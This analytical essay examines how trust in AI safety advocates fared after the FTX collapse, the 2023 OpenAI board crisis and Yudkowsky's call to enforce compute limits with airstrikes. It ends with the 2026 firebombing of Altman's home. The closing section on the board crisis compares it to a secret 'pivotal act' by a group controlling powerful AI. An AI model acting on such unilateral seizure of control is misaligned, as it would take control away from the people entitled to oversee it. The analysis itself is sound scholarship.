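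Slovic's asymmetry principle had suggested that people without a firm opinion would change their views the most, but here they couldn't, because they didn't know that FTX was connected to effective altruism. Car buyers could easily see that BMW was German like Volkswagen, but to blame effective altruists for FTX, a person had to know that they existed and that Bankman-Fried was one of them. Public memory of FTX is also fading, with 16% of American adults saying by early 2025 that they had heard of it, down three points since the previous summer.

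### Whether it came back

Rethink Priorities surveyed members again between 11 December 2023 and 3 January 2024 and reported the results in March. The OpenAI board crisis had happened before this survey, so the FTX collapse was no longer the only recent scandal. The table combines this survey with the larger ones before and after it.

| | Average satisfaction with the community (1–10) |
|---|---|
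| 2020 | 7.26 |
| 2022, all answers | 7.16 |
| Late 2022, after the collapse | 6.99 |
| December 2023 to January 2024 | 6.77 |
| 2024 | 7.11 |

A year after the collapse, satisfaction was lower than in the first weeks. Trust in CEA and Open Philanthropy had also fallen slightly, and 41% of respondents agreed that the movement had a "vacuum of leadership". Only 398 people took part, some of them through a forum post that attracted less satisfied members, so the further fall may partly reflect who answered, but satisfaction clearly had not recovered quickly.

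FTX was by then one grievance among several. Of the 304 people who gave reasons for being dissatisfied, 13% named FTX as a very important reason and 4% named the OpenAI affair, while 22% complained about which causes the movement put first. Many members seem to have kept their beliefs but avoided the label. Among all respondents, 31% had stopped using the name "effective altruism" while still promoting its projects or ideas, and another 15% had temporarily stopped promoting it at all. Only 2.5% had stopped donating.

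The difference between the 2020 and 2024 averages is too small to be statistically reliable, but this is weaker evidence of a return to normal than it seems. People who left in disgust don't answer the survey, and newcomers are happier than veterans. Those who joined in 2024 gave an average of 7.55, compared with 6.25 for those who joined before 2010. New members can therefore raise the average even if nobody who lost trust in 2022 has regained it. The 2022 average is also a misleading baseline, because it mixes answers from before and after the collapse.

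Participation recovered later and more clearly. *CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026) reports that CEA's programmes shrank moderately in 2023 and 2024, then grew by 20–25% in 2025. Attendance at the main conferences rose from 2,294 to 2,943, but the number of people logging in to the forum rose by only 1%. CEA reported in early 2026 that the newsletter was about to reach 64,000 subscribers, some 5,000 more than in September 2023.

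Giving also recovered. Giving What We Can received more than 1,000 new pledges in the year to early 2026, up 24%. Total donations through the wider network of effective-giving organisations rose about 40% to almost $2 billion a year, according to an early estimate.

This turnaround came partly from a change of policy. CEA deliberately put growth aside in 2024, as its *Stewardship* strategy explains, and made it a priority again in 2025, with more events and marketing. The low numbers of 2024 therefore make the movement look more unpopular than it was, and the rise in 2025 overstates how much trust returned. In *Building sustainable momentum*, CEA's leaders Zach and Oscar described much better morale among members and a public reputation that had at least stabilised, but said that perceived damage to the movement's name still made some candidates nervous about taking communications jobs at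 CEA.

On this evidence, satisfaction took about two years to return to near its old level, and growth took closer to three to resume. The loss had taken only weeks, and recovery is slower than loss, as the asymmetry principle predicts. Whether trust in the leaders came back is less clear, because conference attendance and pledges can rise while people still doubt those in charge.

### AI safety as distinct from effective altruism

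None of these surveys included a question about trust in AI safety researchers or advocates. The nearest substitute is the responses of members who gave high priority to long-term causes, which included AI risk. These members reported fewer concerns after FTX than others did, were more likely to think the community had responded well, and trusted Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours more. Members who put global poverty and mental health first were more concerned and more likely to say they would distance themselves.

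This is a little surprising, because the Future Fund had mainly supported long-term causes, and people who worked on them had the most reason to feel betrayed. They may have discounted the bad news because they were already committed to the cause, as people with firm views on genetically modified food did. Or they may have trusted the leaders more to begin with. Either way, the result describes what AI safety's supporters inside the movement thought and can't show how anyone else saw its advocates.

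West gathered informal reports from fundraisers for organisations under Effective Ventures. A couple of significant donors had become more cautious about funding the movement's growth, a few others gave more to fill the gap, and most hardly changed. His best guess was that fundraising for particular causes had hardly suffered. If that included AI safety, donors were distinguishing between the work and the movement that had promoted it. The reports may understate the harm, though, because fundraisers would hear least from donors who had quietly lost interest.

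The available data on public opinion are about AI itself. *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence (Wave 2 of Pulse)* (Jamie E and Moss, 2025) used the same 2025 survey to measure concern about AI, not trust in AI safety advocates.

The most important gap in the data concerns people who knew enough to connect FTX with AI safety but didn't belong to the movement, such as machine-learning researchers, technology workers in San Francisco and government staff. The movement's opponents later brought up Bankman-Fried when addressing some of them. When a reader asked West whether anyone planned to survey groups like these, he knew of no such plans. He had heard that people in policy were "unusually spooked" by FTX and found this plausible, but he suspected that effective altruists working in policy overestimated how much outsiders cared.

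## Why did the OpenAI board lose its support within five days?

The four directors who fired Sam Altman on a Friday had the legal right to do so, but by Monday evening almost nobody at OpenAI was willing to work under them. The loss of trust after FTX appeared over months in surveys and newsletter counts, while at OpenAI it was visible within a weekend because staff and investors could act on it at once. Their motives are harder to establish, since a signature on a protest letter doesn't show whether the signer distrusted the directors or feared for the value of her shares.

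### The board's power on paper

OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of the board remove any director in writing, without warning or a formal meeting. At the start of 2023 the board had nine members, so removing Altman would have taken five votes. Three members left that year, leaving six, so four votes were enough. Altman and his ally Greg Brockman, the chairman, held two of the seats. Sutskever and the independent directors, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo, held the other four. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in the company but had no seat on the board.

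In an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year but had been waiting for a board majority that was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. At the independent directors' request, he compiled a memo of evidence against Altman, which ran to 52 pages, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). The memo accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Most of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo by disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to shut the discussions down.

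So the secrecy had a practical purpose, but it also kept the directors from finding out how staff and investors would react.

### From Friday to Wednesday

The directors told Altman they were firing him on a video call at about noon in San Francisco on 17 November, minutes before they announced it publicly. He testified that he called this "a terrible way to execute it" and was told it was too late to stop, according to Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge. Microsoft's executives had about a minute's notice. The directors also removed Brockman as chairman but announced that he would keep his job at the company. He resigned within hours and three senior researchers followed, so OpenAI had already lost some of its most important technical staff.

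In its announcement, the board claimed that the decision followed a "deliberative review process". It also restated OpenAI's mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, benefits all humanity. The only reason it gave was that Altman had not been "consistently candid", and it offered no example. The charge sounded serious enough for readers to suspect a crime. Staff were then told in an internal memo that there had been no "malfeasance", which ruled out the worst explanations but left them without another.

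The executives turned against the board next. In a meeting after the firing, they told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that destroying it would be contrary to its mission. Sutskever remembered Toner replying that it would be consistent with the mission. This was a defensible reading of a charity's duties, because the board owed its loyalty to humanity and not to the business. But the executives took it to mean that the directors might accept losing everything the staff had built. Over the same weekend, Microsoft and several venture capital firms pressed for Altman's return.

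On Sunday Altman came to the office to negotiate. Murati, now interim chief executive, wanted to rehire him, so the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming service Twitch. Dozens of employees announced they were leaving. In a memo to staff, the board wrote that Altman had "lost the trust of the board of directors" but again cited no incidents (Deccan Herald, 2023).

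On Monday Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new research team. It also assured OpenAI's employees that it had jobs for all of them, so they risked much less by threatening to resign. Fortune (2023) reported that more than 500 of 700 staff had signed a letter demanding the board's resignation. The final count was about 745 of 770, or 97%. The letter, printed in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*, called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" and accused them of "negotiating in bad faith". It also quoted the remark about destroying the company.

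Sutskever signed it too and publicly regretted his part in the firing, which left three directors holding out. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported that they were prepared to test whether employees would quit, while investors explored legal action against the directors.

The board gave in late on Tuesday. Altman and Brockman returned to the company but not to the board, and Altman agreed to an investigation into the affair. The technology executive Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers joined D'Angelo on the new board. According to California Insider, Altman later said the board had the legal ability to fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called a governance failure of its own.

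### What turned people against the directors

The board began to lose support because Altman's firing came as a surprise. Brockman and the three researchers resigned before anyone could know that the directors would keep refusing to explain themselves. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the affair for the new board. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the review found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders or hearing Altman's side, and had not expected to destabilise the company. Sutskever likewise said in his deposition that he had thought employees would not "feel strongly either way".

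The board's failure to explain its decision did more harm each day. The directors likely held back in part because they felt unable to reveal how much of their evidence had come from Murati, as Keach Hagey reported in *The Optimist*, her 2025 biography of Altman. If so, they were protecting a source who was by then working to bring Altman back.

A full explanation probably would not have saved the board, since Sutskever and Murati knew the case against Altman better than almost anyone and both changed sides. Sutskever testified that "the company would be destroyed" if he had not changed sides, CTech reported. Murati gave a similar reason, according to Particle's *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*. A third witness, Rosie Campbell, worked on AI safety at OpenAI and signed the letter.

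| | Later testimony about Altman or OpenAI | Action in November 2023 | Reason given for backing his return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sutskever | Altman lied and set executives against one another | Voted to fire him, then signed the letter | The company would otherwise be destroyed |
| Murati | Altman told people contradictory things and misled her about a safety review | Supplied evidence, then supported his return | The company was at risk of falling apart |
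| Campbell | OpenAI had moved from research towards products | Signed the letter | Staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care less about safety |

Information alone might have kept the staff on the directors' side on Friday, before the company seemed close to collapse, but by Monday it probably would not have been enough. The table also shows that support for Altman's return was a poor measure of trust in him, as the job-interview experiments would suggest.

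Employees also had a lot of money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy shares from staff at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The Information reported that by Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell expected the deal to fail or the price to fall. Fortune called the deal "as good as dead" without Altman. After he returned, The Information reported that the sale of up to $1 billion of stock, and possibly more, was going ahead again.

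Some employees were frank about this afterwards. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* repeats remarks they made to Business Insider. One conceded that Altman was "not the best CEO" but pointed to the "millions and millions of dollars" at stake. A former employee called the threat to join Microsoft "sort of a bluff". A few anonymous comments can't show how many people signed the letter for money. The timing can't show it either, because anyone who wanted the sale to go through also had to want Altman back.

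Loyalty best explains why people left on the first night, since they acted before the sale was visibly in danger. It explains the later signatures less well. According to Wccftech, some employees felt pressed to sign. Altman was also likely to return, and nobody would have wanted to be among the few who had not asked for him. The first few hundred signatures are therefore better evidence of loyalty than the last few hundred.

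The directors may have had little trust to lose. Sutskever said he had not dealt with Toner or McCauley often, and saw them at the office about as often as the board met. If the chief scientist barely knew them, most employees must have known little more than their names. The directors had authority over people who had no particular reason to trust them, which mattered only when the directors asked them to accept a serious accusation on their word.

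### Was it a safety coup?

Much of the distrust of the directors' motives came from a belief that they had fired Altman to slow AI down. The belief was plausible. Toner and McCauley had ties to effective altruism, and Sutskever helped lead OpenAI's research on keeping future AI systems under control. Anonymous sources told Bloomberg that Sutskever and Altman had disagreed about how fast to commercialise AI and how to reduce harm to the public. In October Toner had published a paper that criticised OpenAI and praised its rival Anthropic, which Sutskever thought close to "obviously inappropriate" for a board member. On the day Altman returned, Reuters reported that shortly before the firing, researchers had warned the board about a powerful discovery.

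Altman's allies called his firing a coup from the start. McCauley testified that the directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say "There's been an evil coup", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Her account is second-hand and comes from the losing side. But the word seemed to fit because the board would not explain itself, and investors and politicians soon used it too.

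The directors looked worse for discussing a merger with Anthropic that weekend, in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever recalled that he opposed the merger and that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all. Toner replied that this was false, that she had not brought about the call with Anthropic, and that she disagreed that the others had favoured a merger, according to Marketing AI Institute. Whichever account is right, the board had considered handing the company to a competitor with deep roots in effective altruism, within days of firing its chief executive for reasons it would not give.

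The people best placed to know denied that safety was the board's motive. Shear (2023) wrote on his first night in the job that the board "did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety". Some readers noticed the word "specific", which leaves room for a general disagreement. Shear also had reasons to reassure people, because he needed to keep staff and paying customers. In the same statement, he promised to hire an independent investigator and wrote that the handling of the removal had "seriously damaged our trust".

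WilmerHale had more evidence, from dozens of interviews and over 30,000 documents. It concluded that the board fired Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, security, finances or the pace of development. It also judged that the November announcement had accurately stated the board's reasons, but this finding covers only what the directors believed, not whether Altman had misled them. The review's weakness is that it reported to a committee of the board that replaced those directors, and OpenAI published only a summary.

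Later testimony suggests that safety played an indirect part in Altman's firing. Murati testified that Altman had not told her the truth about whether a new model needed approval from the deployment safety board, the group that checked risky releases. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Sutskever told the court that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", and he counted creating safe AGI among those goals. McCauley worried about weak oversight when the stakes for safety were about to rise.

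So the directors seem to have fired Altman because they no longer believed what he told them, including some of what he said about safety checks, and not because of a particular model or the speed at which OpenAI was moving. WilmerHale and a director could therefore both be truthful if the firm called this a loss of trust and the director said it mattered for safety. But the public had only the announcement, and neither account was available to anyone deciding whether to sign the letter.

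People could oppose the directors without taking the risk any less seriously. Campbell signed for the sake of safety, and Fortune reported that Shear wrote that Altman's return was the path that "maximized safety" while treating everyone involved fairly.

### Whether the directors recovered their standing

The new board was the first to partly vindicate the old one. When the review ended, Taylor, by then the board's chair, told reporters that the old board had "acted in good faith", according to Daily Journal. The review found that the directors had acted within their powers, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024) reported that Toner and McCauley answered in a joint statement that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable", but they still gave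 the public no examples.

Toner gave some reasons for firing Altman on a podcast in May 2024. She said that he had not told the board in advance about the release of ChatGPT or disclosed that he owned OpenAI's startup fund. She also said that two executives had described "psychological abuse" and supplied screenshots as evidence that he lied. That month, news also broke that OpenAI could cancel the equity of departing employees who refused to sign a promise not to criticise it. Altman denied knowing about that provision, and critics accused him of lying. The controversy gave people a new reason to believe Toner, but her account came six months too late to affect the outcome.

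Other insiders became more sympathetic to the board. After winning a Nobel Prize in October 2024, Geoffrey Hinton said he was proud that his former student Sutskever had fired Altman. In April 2025 twelve former employees asked to be heard in support of Musk's lawsuit, and one of them called Altman "a person of low integrity". Two books that year, Hagey's biography and Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, made it widely known that the complaints had come from Altman's senior executives as well as from ideological outsiders.

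Sutskever's deposition was less helpful to the directors. He had taken much of the memo's content from Murati and had not checked it with the people it named as witnesses. He did not recall discussing with the other directors whether they should speak to those people. In one section, he accused Altman of lying about a safety review of the model GPT-4 Turbo, but he did not know whether the review had taken place. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He also called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience.

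Most of the participants testified under oath in the *Musk v. Altman* trial in spring 2026. In video testimony, Toner said there had been "no single cause" but a "pattern of behavior" involving honesty and resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026). She had learned of ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter, which did not surprise her because she was used to the board being poorly informed (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). Murati testified that Altman would say one thing to one person and "completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). Altman rejected the accusations and told the jury that he was honest and trustworthy.

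Musk's lawyers also called David Schizer, an expert on non-profits, who testified that a board should not tolerate a chief executive who gives it unreliable information. He was paid to testify and assumed that the facts Musk's side alleged were true, so his opinion adds little to the evidence about what Altman did.

On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but the judge adopted its finding and dismissed the claims, KTVU's *Live updates* reported. Neither the judge nor the jury decided whether Altman had misled his board.

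The disclosures strengthened the directors' claim that they had acted in good faith and on real complaints, but weakened any claim that they had acted competently. If people forgive incompetence more readily than dishonesty, as the experiments suggest, this should have improved the directors' standing. But nobody seems to have polled the public or AI workers about them both before and after the crisis, so there is no way to measure a recovery. Most of the public probably never had an opinion. Even among the jurors, who came from the San Francisco Bay Area, fewer knew who Altman was than knew who Musk was, and the directors who fired Altman were less famous still.

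The directors and their allies did not regain influence at OpenAI. Campbell was concerned that the new board members lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. In 2024 the company disbanded both of its long-term safety teams, and Sutskever left to found his own company.

### How close this comes to an exposed unilateral act

Of the three episodes, the board crisis most resembles a pivotal act. Four people secretly planned to change who controlled one of the world's leading AI companies, surprised everyone affected, and justified it by a duty to humanity. They kept the plan secret because anyone who learned of it in time could have stopped it, and the same reason would apply to a pivotal act. They also wrongly assumed that the people they had not told would go along with the result, a mistake that anyone planning a pivotal act could easily repeat.

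The firing differs from a pivotal act in several ways, some of which suggest that the reaction to a pivotal act would be worse. The directors broke no law and used no force. They announced the firing themselves and hid only their reasons, whereas an exposed plan for a pivotal act would reach the public through someone else. Employees also got the firing reversed within five days by threatening to resign, but people who objected to a pivotal act could not undo it that way.

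Other differences suggest that people would react less strongly to an exposed plan than they did at OpenAI. The people who turned on the directors had shares to sell and jobs available at another employer, so they risked little by resisting and could make a lot of money. Most people who heard about an exposed plan would have neither, and many might do nothing.

The directors also depended on OpenAI's employees, whom they had surprised. The company was worth very little without its staff, so employees could effectively veto a decision that the bylaws reserved for the board. A group with an AI powerful enough for a pivotal act might need few employees or none, so it could carry on even if it lost everyone's trust as quickly as the directors did.

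## Did the call to enforce compute limits by force discredit AI safety?

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay gave opponents of the AI safety community a quotation they still use, but it did not visibly slow the spread of concern about AI. Two months after TIME published it, hundreds of leading researchers signed a public warning about human extinction. The essay's effect on trust in AI safety advocates is harder to judge, because nobody seems to have polled people about the advocates before and after it appeared. Most of the evidence shows how different audiences reacted, and many of them reacted more to his prediction that everyone would die than to his call to enforce limits with airstrikes if necessary.

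### What Yudkowsky proposed

Yudkowsky wanted an international agreement to halt large training runs and impose compute limits. He considered one exception, for AI trained only to solve problems in biology, but would have dropped it if it complicated matters. His plan called for force in one case, an airstrike on a large cluster of chips in a country outside the agreement. He wrote in TIME that other governments should fear a war with that country less than they feared the cluster. He also wanted nuclear-armed members of the agreement to say in advance that they would accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to prevent large training runs.

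The force would come from states, under a rule they had published in advance, and a government could avoid the strike by not building the cluster. By contrast, a private individual who firebombs a laboratory chooses the target, weighs the evidence and sets the punishment alone, and the victims have nobody to appeal to. If strong belief were enough to justify that attack, it would also justify attacks by anyone else with strong beliefs.

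Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with local politics. He thinks the rules cities use to block new housing are wrong and, like all laws, ultimately rest on force. But he would not endorse shooting a councillor who enforced them.

The distinction is less clear for the strike itself. Most treaties bind only the countries that sign them, so bombing a country that never signed looks more like preventive war than policing. Yudkowsky conceded that this would be "extraordinary" and cited Israel's 1981 raid on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor, as a precedent. But the UN Security Council unanimously condemned that raid as a violation of the UN Charter. To make such strikes lawful, states would probably need new international law or a Security Council decision, which China or Russia could veto.

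He did not expect any government to adopt the plan. He said he had spelled out the threat because governments that are vague about what would make them fight can stumble into war, as he thought they had in both world wars.

### How the airstrike became a nuclear threat

Yudkowsky had asked governments to go ahead with a conventional strike even if the other country might respond with nuclear weapons. VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* misreported this as a call for the world to "threaten to nuke countries that won't stop researching the new technology", even though it quoted his own words further down. On 31 March he added that he still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first.

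VICE also raised an objection that does not depend on misreading Yudkowsky. A conventional strike on a data centre in China or the United States would start a war between nuclear powers, whoever fired the first missile. VICE thought it absurd to run that present risk to prevent a danger that may never arrive.

Whether this objection succeeds depends mainly on how likely AI is to kill everyone. In an invented example, a strike has a 10% chance of starting a nuclear war that kills four billion people, and it is certain to remove the danger from the cluster. The strike then saves lives on average only if the chance that the cluster would kill all eight billion people is above:

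(0.10 × 4 billion) ÷ 8 billion = 5%

Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 50% should support the strike, but not someone who puts it at 1%. The threshold for supporting it would be lower if future generations count, and higher if the intelligence behind the strike might be wrong. Yudkowsky thought extinction was the obvious result of building such an AI, so his conclusion follows fairly directly from his premise. Most readers did not share that premise, so even an accurate report of what he wrote could have left them thinking he was reckless.

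A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where Yudkowsky's ideas have long been influential, made nearly the same point under *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a post about the essay. He put the risk of ruin at around 1% and thought most people would agree that the proposals were "deranged" at that level of risk. Another user replied that 1% of eight billion is 80 million people, enough to justify decades of safety research. This is a good argument for research, but it gives weaker support to bombing.

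Other critics said that Yudkowsky had called for violence. He called this hysteria, saying that people don't ordinarily describe taxes or policing as violence and that he had only been honest about what enforcement can involve. He also warned that blurring the distinction between enforcement and violence "may even encourage actual terrorism". People who want a treaty have less reason to reject firebombing if they come to see the two as the same kind of thing.

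### The first reactions

The essay came up at the White House within a day. According to the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), Fox's Peter Doocy asked on 30 March whether the government would regulate AI, as the signers of the open letter wanted. Jean-Pierre pointed to an existing blueprint for AI policy. Doocy then quoted an expert from Yudkowsky's institute as saying that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked whether she agreed that this did not sound good. The room laughed. "It sounds crazy," he said. "But is it?" Jean-Pierre repeated that the government had a process, thanked him for the drama and moved on. Another reporter soon introduced a question as "a little more serious".

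Neither of them mentioned airstrikes. The room laughed at the prediction alone, and Mediaite's *Fox's Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room* treated the exchange as comedy. The laughter is some evidence of Yudkowsky's low standing in Washington that week, but the exchange also brought the risk of extinction to the White House press corps, perhaps for the first time. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* followed the exchange with a straightforward account of his argument, and Business Insider led with his call to shut AI down.

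Reactions among people who follow AI closely were mixed. The economist Tyler Cowen took the essay's directness as a sign that Yudkowsky was not so intelligent. Roon, a well-known pseudonymous commentator on AI, praised its honesty and said he looked down on people who expected doom but would not say such things openly.

The AI safety community was divided too. Some members feared that the essay would cost them credibility with people who took the problem seriously but still wanted to use AI to improve the world. One sympathetic writer said he would have asked for the same treaty without the two sentences everyone quoted. Defenders on LessWrong liked its frankness. One had noticed that outsiders suspected the open letter of being a ploy by companies losing the race, and thought nobody could suspect Yudkowsky of that. Another said a friend with no technical background had sent her the essay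 unprompted.

One effective altruist showed the essay to four friends outside the movement. One could not see why an AI would want to kill everyone, but thought that if experts believed it, drastically slowing down made sense. Another agreed that AI needed safeguards but found the essay overwrought. These friends are far from a representative sample, but their answers suggest that a reader could find Yudkowsky excessive and still finish the essay more worried about AI.

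### Concern kept rising

If the essay had discredited the idea of AI risk, we should see it in polls from the following months. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. In another poll from around the time of the essay, 46% of Americans and 60% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned that AI could end human life on Earth.

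A pause was also popular. Rethink Priorities, which surveys effective altruists, estimated that spring that 51% of American adults would support a pause on some kinds of AI research and 25% would oppose it. There is no good earlier poll to compare this with, because few people had heard of a pause before the open letter.

Researchers became more willing to speak out as well. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, left Google at the start of May to talk freely about the dangers. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, hundreds of other researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. If the essay had made the subject disreputable among scientists, so many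 of them would hardly have signed such a statement nine weeks later.

The polls make it unlikely that Yudkowsky did large and lasting harm to concern about the risk. But none of this shows that the essay helped, since concern might have risen as much or more without him.

The signatures are much weaker evidence of trust in the people who warn of the danger, because signing the statement did not commit anyone to Yudkowsky's policy or any other. Its brevity may have appealed to researchers who wanted to acknowledge the danger without having to answer questions about bombing. Yudkowsky may also have made more moderate advocates look reasonable by comparison.

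The policy record is similarly ambiguous. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report training runs that used more than 10^26 operations, a threshold above any model then known. Yudkowsky had also wanted governments to monitor computing power, but the order did not cap it or threaten force. Officials were evidently still willing to base regulation on computing power after the airstrike passage was published, though they may not have read it.

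### When others proposed strikes

Two years later, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also wrote about attacks on data centres. *Superintelligence Strategy* compared advanced AI to nuclear weapons and described a form of deterrence that it called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which a state that tried to dominate through AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals would probably begin with spying and covert cyberattacks, but might go as far as physical strikes on data centres. The paper said this deterrence already existed between the major powers, and recommended making it more stable, for example by building data centres away from cities.

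Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers and the American military.

| | Yudkowsky in TIME (2023) | Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who would use force | An alliance of states enforcing a ban | Rival states, each protecting itself |
| Target | A large cluster in a country outside the agreement | A rival's project to dominate through AI |
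| Means | Airstrike | Sabotage, with physical strikes as a later step |
| Other advanced AI | Large training runs stop everywhere | Development continues |
| Comparison with nuclear weapons | Stopping AI matters more than avoiding nuclear war | Deterrence could work as it does for nuclear weapons |

The paper's reception was calmer. People mostly argued with its strategy, and it did not become notorious as a call to bomb data centres. TechCrunch led its report with the authors' opposition to a government crash programme to build superhuman AI, and analysts at the research organisation RAND questioned whether the deterrence would be stable.

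Who made the case and how they framed it probably explain part of this. Schmidt and Wang had credentials in business and defence, and readers in Washington were used to discussing deterrence. Their paper also described force as something states would use out of self-interest, whereas Yudkowsky described it as a duty that might be worth a nuclear war. The proposals differed in substance too, since Yudkowsky's would have ended a whole line of technology, while the later one left companies and governments free to continue. By 2025 officials had also had two more years to get used to treating AI as a national security issue.

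To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to show people the same passage under different authors' names, and different passages under the same name, which nobody appears to have done. Until someone does, the comparison shows only that an author can raise the possibility of striking data centres without provoking the reaction that Yudkowsky did.

Yudkowsky's institute later changed how it presented its case. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the institute drafted terms for a treaty and introduced it as a way to halt dangerous advances while "preserving access to current, safe AI applications", which sounds far less alarming than shutting everything down.

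### The book

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, held to their position in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a New York Times bestseller published in September 2025. The Decoder's article of the same title reported that Yudkowsky saw milder regulation and "safe labs" as distractions from a binding global shutdown, and quoted him calling anything less "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death".

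Reviewers mostly disputed the argument for extinction. Lawfare's review described the book as ambitious and persuasively written but its central thesis as unproven. The reviewer in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* accepted about half of the case and had been disputing the rest with Yudkowsky for years. The book argues that a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity, that it would almost surely pursue a goal that led it to do so as a side effect, and that every existing plan to prevent this will fail. The reviewer thought the book also relied on two assumptions it barely defended, one about whether anyone could soon build a less dangerous kind of powerful AI. Chilson (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, was harsher and called the evidence a "daisy chain" of thought experiments.

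The essay did not shut Yudkowsky out of public debate. A mainstream publisher published his book two and a half years later, and serious outlets argued with it at length. But he also acquired a fixed public role. The New York Times called him "AI's prophet of doom", which gives people who have never read him a reason to ignore or blame him.

### The attack on Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly tried to break the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building. Federal officials said he was carrying kerosene, a lighter and a document that described a plan to kill Altman, warned of humanity's "impending extinction" and appeared to list other AI chief executives (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Attempted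 firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash*, 2026). He also allegedly wrote that if he was going to urge others to kill, he "must lead by example" (OPB, *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home*, 2026).

Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder. In July, ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that a judge had scheduled his preliminary hearing and that more information had emerged about his mental health.

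There had been a similar threat five months earlier. OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers warned police that Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of the protest group Stop AI, had threatened to murder people at its offices. Kirchner had previously belonged to PauseAI, a campaign to halt development of the most advanced AI. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI's American branch, told Goldman (2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*) that she had expelled him because he supported breaking the law.

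Moreno-Gama had a looser connection to both groups. He had joined PauseAI's public chat forum on Discord about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages. In one, from December 2025, he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." He asked on Stop AI's forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when told it would.

The clearest account of Moreno-Gama's reading comes from a hostile source, the investor Garry Tan, who wrote that Moreno-Gama had recommended Yudkowsky and Soares's book to other PauseAI members four months before the attack. In *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, Tan also called him a PauseAI member with six "community roles". PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) said that he had no role and had taken part in no campaigns. Both statements about his roles may be literally true, because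 Discord calls a tag on a user's account a "role". Even if Tan is right about the recommendation, the book can't have first drawn Moreno-Gama to the subject, because he had joined the Discord server more than a year before the book came out.

### Who took the blame

Officials and investors blamed the wider community within days. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote, "The doomers need to take a serious look at what they have helped incite." His colleagues went on to attack effective altruism more broadly that year. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticised the protest groups, told Goldman that nobody should be surprised if a follower was driven to extreme action when Yudkowsky and others kept insisting extinction was imminent.

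Tan revived the old passage, writing that Yudkowsky had "called for airstrikes on data centers" and omitting the treaty that the strikes were meant to enforce. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, complained in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* that people were still misrepresenting the TIME essay by equating government enforcement with threats of violence. But the passage was only supporting evidence. Krishnan and Weiss-Blatt were objecting to the prediction of extinction, which advocates can't retract without giving up their reason for speaking.

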